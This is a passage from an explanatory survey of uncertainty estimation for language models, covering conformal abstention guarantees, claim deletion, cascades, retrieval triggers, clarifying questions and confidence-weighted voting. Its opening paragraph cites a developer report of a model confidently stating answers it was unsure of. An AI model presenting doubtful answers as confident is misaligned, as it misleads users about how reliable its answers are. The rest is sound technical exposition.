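Developers have reported the same trade-off. In the system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model abstained less often than Mythos 5 when answering factual questions without access to sources, and that it gave more right answers and more wrong ones, with a slightly lower net score. In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

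### The supply of labels

The most practical objection to learning from labelled outcomes is that someone has to label them. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to work without these labels. A new version of a model will also get different questions right, so a developer has to collect labels again after each major update.

One reply is that labels can take little work to produce where an answer key already exists. A program can mark thousands of sampled answers, and the same marks can be used for both accuracy and confidence. Kadavath and colleagues marked thirty sampled answers per question this way. Damani and colleagues needed no more labels than ordinary training on right and wrong answers does.

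However, answer keys cover only some of the questions people ask, and automatic marking makes mistakes. Damani and colleagues marked HotpotQA answers by exact text match, which marks a correct answer wrong if it is worded differently. Kalai and colleagues note that a more flexible judge, such as another language model, sometimes accepts incorrect long answers. A model trained on these marks learns to predict which answers will be marked correct.

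### Confidence on unfamiliar subjects

Even with accurate labels, a model may learn signs of error in one subject that don't apply in others. The table compares AUROC on the training subject with AUROC on other subjects. It includes a result from *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026), which also trained Qwen2.5-7B with a Brier reward.

| Method and model | Training subject | AUROC there | New subject | AUROC there |
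|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(IK), 52B (Kadavath and colleagues) | Trivia | 0.86 | School arithmetic | 0.62 |
| Separate estimator, Qwen3-8B (Lee and Lee) | Mathematics | 0.83 | Six sets of facts and reasoning | 0.57 |
| RLCR, Qwen3-8B (Lee and Lee) | Mathematics | 0.76 | The same six sets | 0.66 |
| RL-ARC, Qwen3-8B (Lee and Lee) | Mathematics | 0.83 | The same six sets | 0.69 |
| Brier reward, Qwen2.5-7B (*From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*) | Trivia and Google searches | 0.83 | School arithmetic | 0.67 |
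| RLCR, Qwen2.5-7B (Damani and colleagues) | HotpotQA | 0.69 | Six other datasets | 0.68 |

The estimator trained separately from the model shows the largest drop. Damani and colleagues suggest that training the model itself might transfer better because the model can reason about its uncertainty in words and reuse what it computed while solving the problem, and because its confidence has to keep adapting as its answers improve. They did not test these explanations separately.

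Lee and Lee also measured Qwen3-8B's stated confidence before any of this training. On the six new datasets, its AUROC was 0.65, almost the same as after RLCR and 0.04 below their own method, RL-ARC. Training on labels had therefore done little to improve its ranking of answers on unfamiliar subjects. It did improve calibration, reducing the error from 0.34 to 0.22 with RLCR and to 0.17 with RL-ARC.

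Proponents can reply that broader training helps. When Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on trivia, simple arithmetic, story completion and programming together, its AUROC on school word problems rose from 0.62 to 0.75, although the training included none of those problems. Larger models also transferred better. But the broader training also shifted the model from mostly underconfident on the word problems to overconfident.

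An estimator can still rank answers well on a new subject when its calibration fails. On Damani and colleagues' six other datasets, AUROC held steady while the calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.21. In such cases, an operator can check a sample of answers from the new subject and adjust the confidence scale. If answers given with 90% confidence are right 70% of the time, the system can report 70% instead. This rescaling does not change AUROC, so it cannot repair an estimator whose AUROC has fallen from 0.83 to 0.57.

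## The view that only a statistical theorem gives a guarantee

An operator can improve a confidence estimate by checking a sample of answers and rescaling, but this doesn't show how far to trust the estimate. On another view, no score described so far, whether an entropy, a probe's output or a stated confidence, supports a claim about reliability until the operator uses it with a calibration set and a theorem to guarantee an error rate chosen in advance. The score need not be a probability, and nobody has to know why it works. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) uses the score only to rank answers.

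Many of the theorems come from conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alex Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out in a 2005 book.

### Split conformal prediction with 99 examples

The standard version, split conformal prediction, needs a calibration set that played no part in training. It is easiest to follow on multiple-choice questions, where a program can list every possible answer. A natural score for an option is its surprise, −ln p. With 99 labelled questions and a 10% error target, the steps are:

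1. Run the model on the 99 questions and record the surprise of the correct option each time.
2. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
3. Multiply 99 + 1 by 0.9, rounding up if necessary. This gives 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score.
4. For a new question, return every option whose surprise is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 2 nats, which corresponds to a probability of 0.135. If the model assigns four options probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04, the program returns the first two. If it assigns one option 0.95, the program returns only that one. Under the theorem, the returned set contains the correct option with a probability of at least 90%, and this probability is called the set's coverage.

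The proof assumes that the questions are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the new question with the calibration questions would not change their joint probability. The correct option for the new question also has a score, still unknown, which brings the total to 100. Under exchangeability, this score is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks. It is at or below the threshold when it is among the lowest 90, which has a 90% chance. The argument does not depend on how accurate the model is or how its scores are distributed.

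The extra 1 in step 3 stands for the new question. A 10% target needs at least nine examples. With eight, the formula gives the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the program would have to return every option.

The 90% is an average over calibration sets as well as over new questions. With 99 calibration examples, an operator's coverage varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so an unlucky operator may get 85%. Coverage can also be lower on some subjects than on others, a problem that *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) addresses. The proof no longer applies if the questions change after calibration.

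### Sets of sampled answers

An open question has too many possible answers for a program to score them all, so *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) builds the set by sampling. The program draws an answer and adds it to the set unless the model gave it a low probability or it closely resembles one already there. It stops when a confidence score for the whole set is high enough, or after twenty samples.

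If each sample were independently right with a known probability, the stopping point would be easy to calculate. At a probability of 0.3, seven samples are enough to bring the chance that none is right below 10%, because 0.7⁷ is about 0.08. Real probabilities are unknown and vary by question, so the three thresholds have to come from a calibration set.

The calibration tests many combinations of thresholds. Suppose the target failure rate is 10%, and one combination produces a set with no right answer on 4 of 100 calibration questions. If the true failure rate were 10%, four or fewer failures would occur only 2.4% of the time, so a single test at 95% confidence would accept the combination. It would not accept a combination with five failures, because five or fewer would occur 5.8% of the time. The procedure also corrects for the number of tests. Its guarantee is stronger than the one in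 the multiple-choice example because it holds for at least 95% of calibration sets, not just on average over them.

Quach and colleagues tested the method on trivia questions with LLaMA-13B, an open model from 2023. The average failure rate stayed at or below the target. Using the model's probabilities to decide when to stop sampling produced sets that were, on average, less than half the size of those produced by drawing a fixed number of samples.

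A multiple-choice program can always return every option, but a program that builds its set from samples can't include a right answer the model never sampled. If twenty samples include no right answer on 15% of questions, no choice of thresholds can bring the failure rate below 15%. If the target is below 15%, the procedure reports that it found no valid thresholds. Drawing more samples helps when right answers are uncommon, but it soon becomes impractical. An answer with probability 0.001 has a 2% chance of appearing in twenty samples, and about 2,300 samples are needed to raise that to 90%. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, criticize some sampling-based methods for assuming that the right answer is always among the samples.

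Quach and colleagues' guarantee also depends on the rule that marks answers as acceptable. They prove that the guarantee still holds when the rule is too strict. For trivia, they required an exact match, so some answers marked wrong were right, and the true failure rate could only be lower than the measured one. A rule that is too lenient makes the measured failure rate too low.

### Deleting doubtful claims

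A user given a set of candidate answers must still choose among them. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, instead return a single answer, made less specific until it is likely to be correct. Their program splits the model's answer into separate claims, scores each one, deletes those below a threshold and merges the rest. In their best version, the score is the number of times the claim appears in five newly sampled answers.

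For each calibration question, a person marks the claims as true or false, and the program finds the lowest threshold that removes every false one. Suppose an answer contains four claims that appear in 5, 5, 3 and 1 of the fresh samples, and the third is false. The safe threshold for this question is 4, which keeps the first two claims and removes the other two. With 99 calibration questions and a 10% target, the program again uses the 90th smallest of these safe thresholds. By the same argument about ranks, there is at least a 90% chance that every claim left in a new answer is true.

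An empty answer counts as correct, so the method can meet any target if it has enough calibration examples, but the answers lose information. Mohri and Hashimoto tested GPT-4 (2023) on fifty questions from each of three datasets. About 30% of its biographies were entirely correct before deletion, and raising this to 80% removed around half of the claims. On Google search questions, raising the share of entirely correct answers by about 15 percentage points removed a quarter of the claims. On mathematics problems, a similar gain removed about a tenth. A biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy lost his date and place of birth and a claim about award nominations, but kept his job at *The Globe and Mail*.

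The two researchers marked all the claims themselves, because they had found many errors in earlier work by crowd-workers. They then repeatedly split each set of 50 questions at random, calibrating on 25 and testing on the other 25. The average results closely matched the targets, but results from individual splits had a standard deviation of about 9 points. Part of this variation comes from having only 25 test questions.

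A false claim that the model repeats in all five samples gets the highest possible score, so the program can remove it only by deleting every claim. Deletion also works better for lists of facts than for arguments, because a later step in an argument may depend on one that the program removed. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) adapts the method to reasoning.

### Abstaining with a bounded error

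For short answers there may be nothing to delete, and the system has to answer or abstain. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, whose team overlaps with the one that inserted earlier answers into the prompt, designed a rule for this case. Their score counts how many of ten sampled answers match the model's main answer. The system answers when the count reaches a threshold, which is the loosest one that satisfies

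(wrong answers given + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

on n calibration questions, where α is the error limit. With 99 questions and a 10% limit, the system may give at most nine wrong answers.

This rule comes from conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction from sets to other kinds of loss. The proof again adds the new question to the calibration questions. Suppose an operator knew all 100 outcomes and chose the loosest threshold that produced at most ten wrong answers. Each question is equally likely to be the new one, so the chance that the system answers it wrongly is at most 10 in 100. In practice the operator doesn't know the new outcome, so the rule counts it as an error. This can only make the threshold stricter, and a stricter threshold never adds a wrong answer.

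Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested the rule with Gemini Pro (2023). On a dataset about people's schedules, where answers are often long, they set a 10% limit on wrong answers and calibrated on 3,200 questions. With the match count as the score, the system abstained on 11% of questions and answered 6.5% wrongly. With the answer's log-probability, it abstained on 22% and answered 8.4% wrongly. Both error rates were within the limit, but using log-probability doubled the abstentions. On trivia questions with short answers, the two scores performed about equally well.

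A model marked these answers, and it made four mistakes on the 100 long answers that the researchers checked by hand. They calculated that the true error rate could be up to 5 percentage points higher than the measured one, so a certified error rate of 10% could mean a true rate of 15%.

### Two promises that sound alike

Conformal abstention limits the chance that the system answers a question and gets it wrong. A user who has just received an answer needs a different figure, which is the share of answers that are wrong. The two are related by

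chance of answering wrongly = answer rate × error rate among answers

A model that is wrong 25% of the time could meet a 5% limit on the chance of answering wrongly by answering only a fifth of questions, chosen at random, because 0.2 × 0.25 is 0.05. A quarter of its answers would still be wrong. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that withholding answers at random lowers the hallucination rate "without improving a single decision". Every abstention helps to meet the limit, even one that withholds a correct answer.

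In *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, Chen and Li (2026) control the chance of answering wrongly, which they clearly distinguish from the error rate among answers. Their score is the average surprise of the most surprising 10% of tokens in a single answer. For the earlier ten-token sentence with one doubtful year, the score is 1.20 nats, while the average surprise over all tokens is only 0.13 nats. In longer answers, the score averages several tokens, so one unusual word has less effect.

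The table gives results for Qwen3-8B (2025), which Chen and Li trained further on mathematics and limited to 4,000 or 8,000 tokens per problem. The programming answer rate and the error rates among answers are calculated from their other figures.

| Test | Answer rate | Wrong answers, share of all problems | Wrong answers, share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH (mathematics), 4,000 tokens | 22.5% | 5.8% | 26% |
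| DAPO (mathematics), 4,000 tokens | 41.0% | 7.1% | 17% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming), 8,000 tokens | 59% | 4.8% | 8% |

The share of all problems that the system answers wrongly is similar on Omni-MATH and LiveCodeBench, but an answer to an Omni-MATH problem is about three times as likely to be wrong as an answer to a LiveCodeBench problem. The limit for both mathematics tests was 6.5%. The system slightly exceeded it on DAPO, which is consistent with a guarantee that holds only on average.

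Limiting the chance that the system answers and is wrong is still useful when each error harms the operator and abstentions do little harm, because it limits the number of errors per thousand questions. But Xu and colleagues argue that the error rate among answers is more relevant in practice, because anyone can see whether the system has answered.

### Bounding the error rate among answers

This second quantity, the error rate among answers, is harder to control because it can rise or fall as the threshold loosens. In the earlier table of ten hypothetical answers, score A's error rate went from 0% to 50%, fell to 17% and rose to 50% again. The number of wrong answers rose from zero to five and never fell. The proof of conformal risk control requires a loss that cannot rise when the threshold becomes stricter, so it does not cover this error rate. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective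 Question Answering* (2026) gives a weaker guarantee, which holds only as the calibration set becomes very large.

*COIN* (2025) and Dong and Shinnou use confidence bounds instead. For a fixed threshold and independent questions, each accepted answer is wrong with the same unknown probability R, so the number of errors among n accepted answers follows a binomial distribution. The 95% Clopper–Pearson bound is the error rate at which the observed number of errors or fewer would occur only 5% of the time. If a threshold accepts 200 calibration answers and ten are wrong, the observed error rate is 5% and the bound is 8.3%. Hoeffding's simpler formula gives 13.7% because it doesn't account for the error count varying less when errors are rare.

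An operator who tries several thresholds and keeps the best needs a further correction, because one of them may look good by luck. Under Dong and Shinnou's theorem, the operator fixes a list of K thresholds in advance, divides the permitted failure probability δ by K, and uses the loosest threshold whose bound is below α. With probability at least 1 − δ, either the error rate among answers is at most α or the procedure returns no threshold. With twenty thresholds, the bound in the example rises from 8.3% to about 11%. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) also describes choosing the threshold on one set of examples and certifying it on another, which avoids the correction but splits the labels between the two tasks.

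Dong and Shinnou used semantic entropy from ten samples as their score and tested seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows results for four of these models on trivia questions. The results use the Clopper–Pearson bound and are averaged over random splits of the data into calibration and test halves.

| Model | Error rate without abstaining | Answer rate at a 5% limit | Error rate among those answers | Answer rate at a 10% limit | Error rate among those answers |
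|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 24% | 3.8% | 52% | 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% | 39% | 3.7% | 83% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 72% | 4.2% | 94% | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 62% | 4.0% | 100% | 8.8% |

Llama made more errors overall than the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model but could answer more questions at the 5% limit, so its semantic entropy must have separated right answers from wrong ones better at strict thresholds. These error rates depend on a lenient marking rule that accepted any answer with a similarity to the reference above 0.6.

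The figures are not a clean test of the theorem. The published algorithm tries every score in the calibration set as a threshold, each at the full δ, and keeps the loosest one that passes. Dong and Shinnou justify this by fixed-sequence testing, an established procedure that starts at one end of the list and does not require dividing δ by K. But that procedure requires stopping at the first failure, and their algorithm continues.

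When the limit is too strict for a model, the few thresholds that pass tend to do so by chance. For Vicuna-7B at a 5% limit, 99 of 100 splits produced no threshold, and the threshold from the other split had an error rate of 5.7%. This is consistent with the theorem, which counts the 99 empty results as successes. But an operator who finds a model or score that passes only after trying many should trust the certificate less.

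*LEC* (2025) requires only that the error rate among answers meet the limit on average over calibration sets, which allows looser thresholds. For Qwen2.5-3B on trivia questions with a 10% limit, the measured error rate was 9.9%, compared with 8.8% for the Clopper–Pearson bound, while Hoeffding's formula found no valid threshold. With an average so close to the limit, the error rate could exceed it for many individual calibration sets. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) also proves an average guarantee for finite calibration sets, even though the error rate can rise and fall. The proof requires a valid safety margin for how much the threshold search could shift.

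Xu and colleagues reach the error rate among answers through Bayes' rule:

P(right, given an answer) = P(answer, given right) × P(right) / P(answer)

If the model is right on 60% of questions, and the threshold keeps half of all answers but three-quarters of the right ones, then 90% of the answers given are right (0.75 × 0.6 / 0.5). Conformal arguments bound the two probabilities of answering. For P(right), the model's overall accuracy, Xu and colleagues use the accuracy observed on the calibration set. This is itself an estimate, so the result is not a strict guarantee when the set is small. They tested models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using a score built from the models' internal activations. On average, 75% of the answers were right, the best result among the scores they compared.

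### The price in labels

A high-confidence bound needs many labels, even when every checked answer is right. If the true error rate is ε, the chance that n answers are all correct is (1 − ε)ⁿ. To certify that the error rate is below ε with 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5%:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ε)

For a 1% limit, this gives 299 examples. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) cites the usual shortcut that n trials without an error give a bound of roughly 3/n. The table compares this requirement with the smallest calibration set that conformal prediction or conformal abstention needs for a guarantee that holds only on average. The guarantees are not equivalent because the two kinds of method limit different quantities, so the columns compare only the number of examples needed.

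| Error limit | Fewest labels for an average guarantee | Accepted answers needed at 95% confidence, no errors | The same, with one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 4,742 |

One wrong answer raises the number of accepted answers needed by more than half. The last two columns count only answers that the system would give, so if it answers a fifth of the questions, an operator who labels questions at random needs about 1,500 of them to get 299 accepted answers. Labelling only the accepted ones avoids this, but the operator must then fix the threshold beforehand. Correcting for several thresholds requires more labels, and so does greater confidence. With a 10% limit on the error rate, the operator needs 29 accepted answers without an error at 95% confidence and 44 at 99%.

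Three thousand labels are easy to collect when an answer key exists. But an error limit of 0.1% would be most valuable in fields such as medicine and law, where an expert may have to check each answer.

### What the score contributes

Every theorem in this section would also hold for a score that assigned random numbers to answers. The score's quality determines how often the system can answer. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates the least that any system must abstain. If the model is wrong on a share μ of questions, and at most a share α of its answers may be wrong, then

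abstention rate ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

If a model is wrong 40% of the time and at most 10% of the answers it gives may be wrong, it must abstain on at least 0.3/0.9, or one third, of the questions. With a perfect score, the system would reach this minimum. Out of 300 questions, it would give all 180 right answers and 20 of the 120 wrong ones, and abstain on the other 100. With a useless score, 40% of the answers are wrong at every threshold, so the system can meet the limit only by never answering. A useful score falls between these extremes. The weaker promise, which limits the chance of answering wrongly across all questions, is easier to meet. A system with a useless score could keep that chance at 10% by answering a quarter of the questions, with 40% of its answers wrong.

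Kotte tested six open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on question answering, classification and the extraction of names and data from text. The uncertainty scores included semantic entropy, agreement among samples and token probabilities. Across 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and strict error limit, three kinds of confidence bound certified 51, 72 and 80 combinations respectively. The main obstacle was the models' error rate. On one set of Google search questions, the models were wrong 80% of the time on average, so even a system with a perfect score would have had to withhold 78% of the answers to meet a 10% limit. Combining the scores improved AUROC slightly but did not increase the number of certified combinations.

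In the same study, thresholds without a certificate exceeded the error limit in 7.5% to 12.5% of settings, close to the 10% failure probability that the certificates allowed. The advantage of a certificate is that the 10% is a proven maximum, whereas a threshold without one has no proven limit on how often it will fail on the next dataset.

Researchers disagree about whether entropy is a suitable score here. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues object that semantic entropy describes the whole distribution of answers, while the system must decide about one particular answer. Dong and Shinnou use it anyway, which is valid because their theorem holds for any score. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* gives no conformal guarantee for the thresholds it tunes.

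Count-based semantic entropy also limits how strict a threshold can be, because no threshold can distinguish between questions on which all ten samples agree. If 6% of the unanimous answers are wrong, even the strictest threshold has an error rate of 6%. A larger calibration set would measure that rate more precisely, but the system still could not meet a 5% limit.

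## What a system can do with the score while it generates

Abstaining keeps a wrong answer from the user but leaves the question unanswered. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues criticize research on language model uncertainty for focusing on when to reject an answer, since a system could often reduce the uncertainty instead. It could consult a person or a stronger model, search for documents, or ask the user what they meant. It can also use uncertainty during generation to choose among tokens or several attempts at a problem.

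### The cause of the uncertainty decides the response

In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) match three causes of uncertainty to different responses. If a question has one answer and the model lacks the knowledge to answer it, the system should look it up or abstain. If several answers are right, the system can offer more than one. If the question leaves out something essential, the system should ask the user. One of their questions asks which football club was the first to win three named European cups (Juventus). The ambiguous version says only "those tournaments", so the system can't tell by searching which ones the user meant.

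A system can't choose among these responses using semantic entropy alone, because the entropy may be 0.69 nats in all three cases. Three open models also rarely asked for clarification when Goloburda and colleagues gave them 539 ambiguous questions. Llama 3.1 8B asked on 3.5% of them, Qwen2.5 14B on 0.7% and Gemma 3 12B on none. But the prompt required a one-sentence response containing only the answer, which probably discouraged the models from asking, so the experiment doesn't show whether they can recognize ambiguity.

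### Handing the question to a person or a stronger model

If the model may simply be wrong, the system can pass the question on. To decide when this is worthwhile, Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, put a dollar price on an error, on waiting time and on an abstention, and add these to the model's fee. If waiting costs nothing, their approach leads to a simple rule for handing over:

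(p − p₂) × price of an error > cost of handing over

Here p is the chance that the current answer is wrong, and p₂ is the chance that the person or stronger model would also get this question wrong.

Suppose an error costs $20, and an expert charges $3 per question and is wrong 5% of the time. Handing a question to the expert then costs $3 + 0.05 × $20, or $4 on average. Keeping an answer with a 30% chance of error costs $6 on average, so the system should hand that question over. It should keep an answer with a 10% chance of error, which costs $2 on average. The two options cost the same when the chance of error is 20%.

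If the alternative is a stronger model that charges 2 cents, using it is worthwhile whenever it reduces the chance of error by more than 0.1 percentage points. Zellinger and Thomson tested cascades, which try one model first and pass doubtful questions to a stronger one, on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. When they put no price on waiting, sending every problem directly to Qwen3 235B (2025) was generally better than using a cascade once an error cost more than $0.10. They found this surprising, but the small improvement needed to justify a stronger model's fee helps to explain it.

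The exception was a cascade that began with Llama 3.1 405B, which beat Qwen alone at error prices of up to $10,000. Llama 3.1 405B was less accurate than the smaller Llama 3.3 70B, but it was better at judging its own answers. However, it graded all the answers in the experiment, which may have made its self-assessment look better than it was.

The cost of an error is hard to estimate. For a medical diagnosis, Zellinger and Thomson put it at about $333, by multiplying a malpractice payout of $500,000 by a chance of about 1 in 1,500 that an error leads to a lawsuit. This leaves out the harm to the patient, so the true cost must be much higher.

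The other difficulty is p₂, because a score computed from a small model's answers contains no direct information about the large model. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, using Gemma 3 1B and Gemma 3 12B on 250 school arithmetic problems. Semantic entropy from ten samples of the small model predicted its errors with an AUROC of 0.87, but whether the large model would fix them with an AUROC of only 0.73.

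The score was still useful. Handing over the 56% of problems with the highest entropy gave an accuracy of 52.8%, compared with 43.5% when the researchers picked the same number at random. The small model alone got 37.2% right and the large one 48.4%. The cascade could beat the large model because the small one was sometimes right where the large one was wrong. (The large model's accuracy is low for school arithmetic, perhaps because the researchers cut off answers at 256 tokens.)

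The ten samples made this cascade more expensive than calling the large model every time. If a small-model answer costs one unit and a large-model answer costs twelve, the cascade costs 10 + 0.56 × 12, or 16.7 units per problem, compared with 12 for the large model alone. With five samples, the AUROC was almost unchanged, and the cascade matched or beat the large model's accuracy for 9.8 to 11.6 units.

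Pishehvar and colleagues had first accepted a similar result on artificial sums, where semantic entropy detected errors with an AUROC of 0.83 and 0.87 in two runs. They withdrew it after finding that a simple rule based on the number of digits and operations did about as well (0.84 and 0.83). On the school problems, the number of solution steps reached an AUROC of only 0.65, so semantic entropy provided information there beyond difficulty alone.

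A cascade can also have more than two stages. *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025) describes a system that keeps the small model's answer if its confidence is high and its uncertainty low, and otherwise asks the large model. If the large model is too uncertain, the system passes the question to a human expert. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) extends the idea to any number of models, with thresholds chosen to give the best quality within a budget.

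Models often fail on the same questions, so abstaining before calling the large model can save money. Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025), in *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, let the small model abstain as well as the large one. Across six benchmarks, this reduced costs by 13.0% and the error rate by 5.0% on average, while the abstention rate rose by 4.1%.

Asking a model to state its confidence takes less computation than drawing ten samples, but it helps only if the stated confidence is informative. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested cascades that score students' work. The cascades cost 76% less than using the large model throughout with Claude models, 49% less with GPT models and 81% less with Gemini models. The Gemini cascade lost a small but statistically significant amount of scoring quality because the small Gemini model's confidence was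 poorly calibrated. The researchers chose the thresholds on the same data they used to measure performance, so the savings may be smaller on new work.

### Searching for documents

Handing a question to a stronger model doesn't help if that model lacks the same facts. Pishehvar and colleagues found this on PopQA, a set of factual questions about subjects of varying fame. Both Gemma models lacked the necessary knowledge, so the team stopped evaluating the score on PopQA and concluded that handing over was the wrong response. Searching for documents is a more natural response.

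A system can search before it answers or wait until the model becomes uncertain partway through. In the second case, the decoding program computes the entropy of the next-token distribution at every step. When the entropy exceeds a threshold, the program pauses, searches using the question and the text so far, adds what it finds to the prompt and resumes. Suppose the model has written "Sotorasib targets KRAS" and the threshold is 0.8 nats. If the model gives three mutations probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the entropy is 1.03 nats and the program searches. If it gives one mutation 0.95 and another 0.05, the entropy is 0.20 nats and the program continues.

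Token entropy is a crude trigger for searching. It rises when the model could phrase a sentence in several ways or when several answers are right, so some searches are unnecessary. If the model is confident in a wrong answer, the system doesn't search. A threshold on the entropy of meanings would avoid the searches caused by varied phrasing, but the system would have to sample several continuations at each point it checked.

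Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' framework measures a document's value by how much it is expected to reduce the answer's entropy. A misleading document can also reduce entropy, so lower entropy after a search does not prove that the answer is right. If the entropy stays high, the search has probably not found the missing fact, and the system can hand the question over or abstain.

### Asking the user

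When the missing information is in the user's head, the system has to choose a question to ask. A natural choice is the one with the highest expected information gain, which is the mutual information between the answer and the user's reply:

gain = H(answer) − average H(answer, given the reply)

Suppose a model asked who has won the most World Series gives the New York Yankees and Yogi Berra a probability of 0.5 each, so the entropy is 0.69 nats. The system could ask, "Do you mean a team or a player?" Either reply leaves only one answer and reduces the entropy to zero, so the information gain is 0.69 nats, or one bit. Asking whether the user means baseball would leave both answers equally likely and gain nothing. If the reply to the team-or-player question instead left a 0.9 to 0.1 split, the remaining entropy would be 0.33 nats and the gain 0.37.

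A question also takes the user's time. In the first case, the reply raises the chance of a right answer from 50% to 100%. If an error costs $1, the question is worth asking only if the time it takes is worth less than $0.50 to the user. If the model would be equally unsure after any reply, the gain is zero, and the system should search or abstain instead.

The system doesn't know the reply to a follow-up question in advance, so it has to simulate one. *CLAIM* (2026) generates several candidate follow-up questions and a simulated reply to each. Several language models then answer the original question again with the reply included. The method groups their answers by meaning and picks the follow-up question that reduced the entropy most. The reduction measures how much more the models agree, not how often they are right.

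*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) instead uses the correct answer during training. The reward for a question depends on how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed reference model gives to the correct answer. A separate reward teaches the model when to ask. Prompting was not enough, because the prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Goloburda and colleagues' models asked too rarely, so a prompt can evidently push a model in either direction.

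*GuessingGame* (2025) tested whether information gain identifies useful questions. One model had to identify a hidden object by asking another model open-ended questions. An increase of one standard deviation in information gain was associated with a 43% shorter expected game, or 19% with a second way of measuring the gain. This supports using information gain to rank questions, but the game consisted only of questions and answers, and a person who wants a quick reply may have less patience for being questioned.

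### Cutting off unlikely tokens

A decoding program can also respond to uncertainty at every token. Min-p sampling removes any token whose probability is less than a fixed fraction of the most probable token's. With a fraction of 0.1, the cut-off is 0.09 when the top token's probability is 0.9, and 0.02 when it is 0.2. Min-p therefore keeps few tokens when the distribution is peaked and many when it is flat. The older top-p method keeps the smallest set of tokens that together hold a fixed share of the probability, such as 90%.

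*Turning Up the Heat* (2024) introduced min-p and reported that it produced better and more diverse text than existing methods. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the evidence and disagreed. The original human study omitted a third of the scores it collected, all for plain sampling without a cut-off. Schaeffer and colleagues compared min-p with plain sampling and top-p on quality and diversity at three temperatures. Min-p was significantly better in five of the twelve comparisons, but in only one after they corrected for the number of tests.

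They also ran their own tests on school arithmetic, with models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters from four families. When each method got the same amount of tuning, min-p was largely indistinguishable from the others. In a rerun with a different prompt format, it scored higher for two of twelve models.

The inventors of min-p ran a second human study and said that it reinforced their findings. Schaeffer and colleagues argued from the same data that min-p did better mainly at high temperatures. Every method scored worse there than at ordinary temperatures, so a user who wanted the best text would not choose those settings. On this evidence, min-p may limit the damage from a high temperature, but we have little reason to expect it to improve text in general.

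None of these tests measured factual reliability, and min-p could reduce it. If a wrong token has a probability of 0.9 and the right one has 0.08, a cut-off of 0.09 removes the right token.

### Weighting and stopping reasoning attempts

For problems with a definite answer, a system can sample many reasoning attempts and return the most common final answer. DeepConf, a method from Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, gives confident attempts more weight and can stop doubtful ones early. It measures confidence at each token by the average surprise of the k most probable candidates:

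confidence = −(1/k) Σ ln p(candidate)

The formula gives high values when one candidate dominates, because the others are then very improbable. The confidence is 3.08 for three candidates with probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, compared with 1.10 for three equally likely candidates.

DeepConf averages these values over a stretch of text, such as the last 2,048 tokens, because an average over a whole attempt can hide one weak passage. It then adds up the confidences of the attempts that gave each answer. If three attempts answer 12 with confidences of 8, 9 and 10, and two answer 15 with confidences of 16 and 17, a majority vote gives 12, but the weighted vote gives 15, by 33 to 27. DeepConf can also discard all but the most confident attempts before the vote.

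The table shows accuracy on two sets of competition problems from 2025. The last column includes only the most confident 10% of the 512 attempts, with confidence measured over each attempt's final 2,048 tokens.

| Model | Problems | One attempt | Majority of 512 | Weighted vote, top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | AIME | 76.9% | 82.3% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek-8B | HMMT | 58.1% | 69.6% | 83.9% |
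| Qwen3-32B | AIME | 71.7% | 80.1% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | HMMT | 51.9% | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME | 91.8% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | HMMT | 78.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

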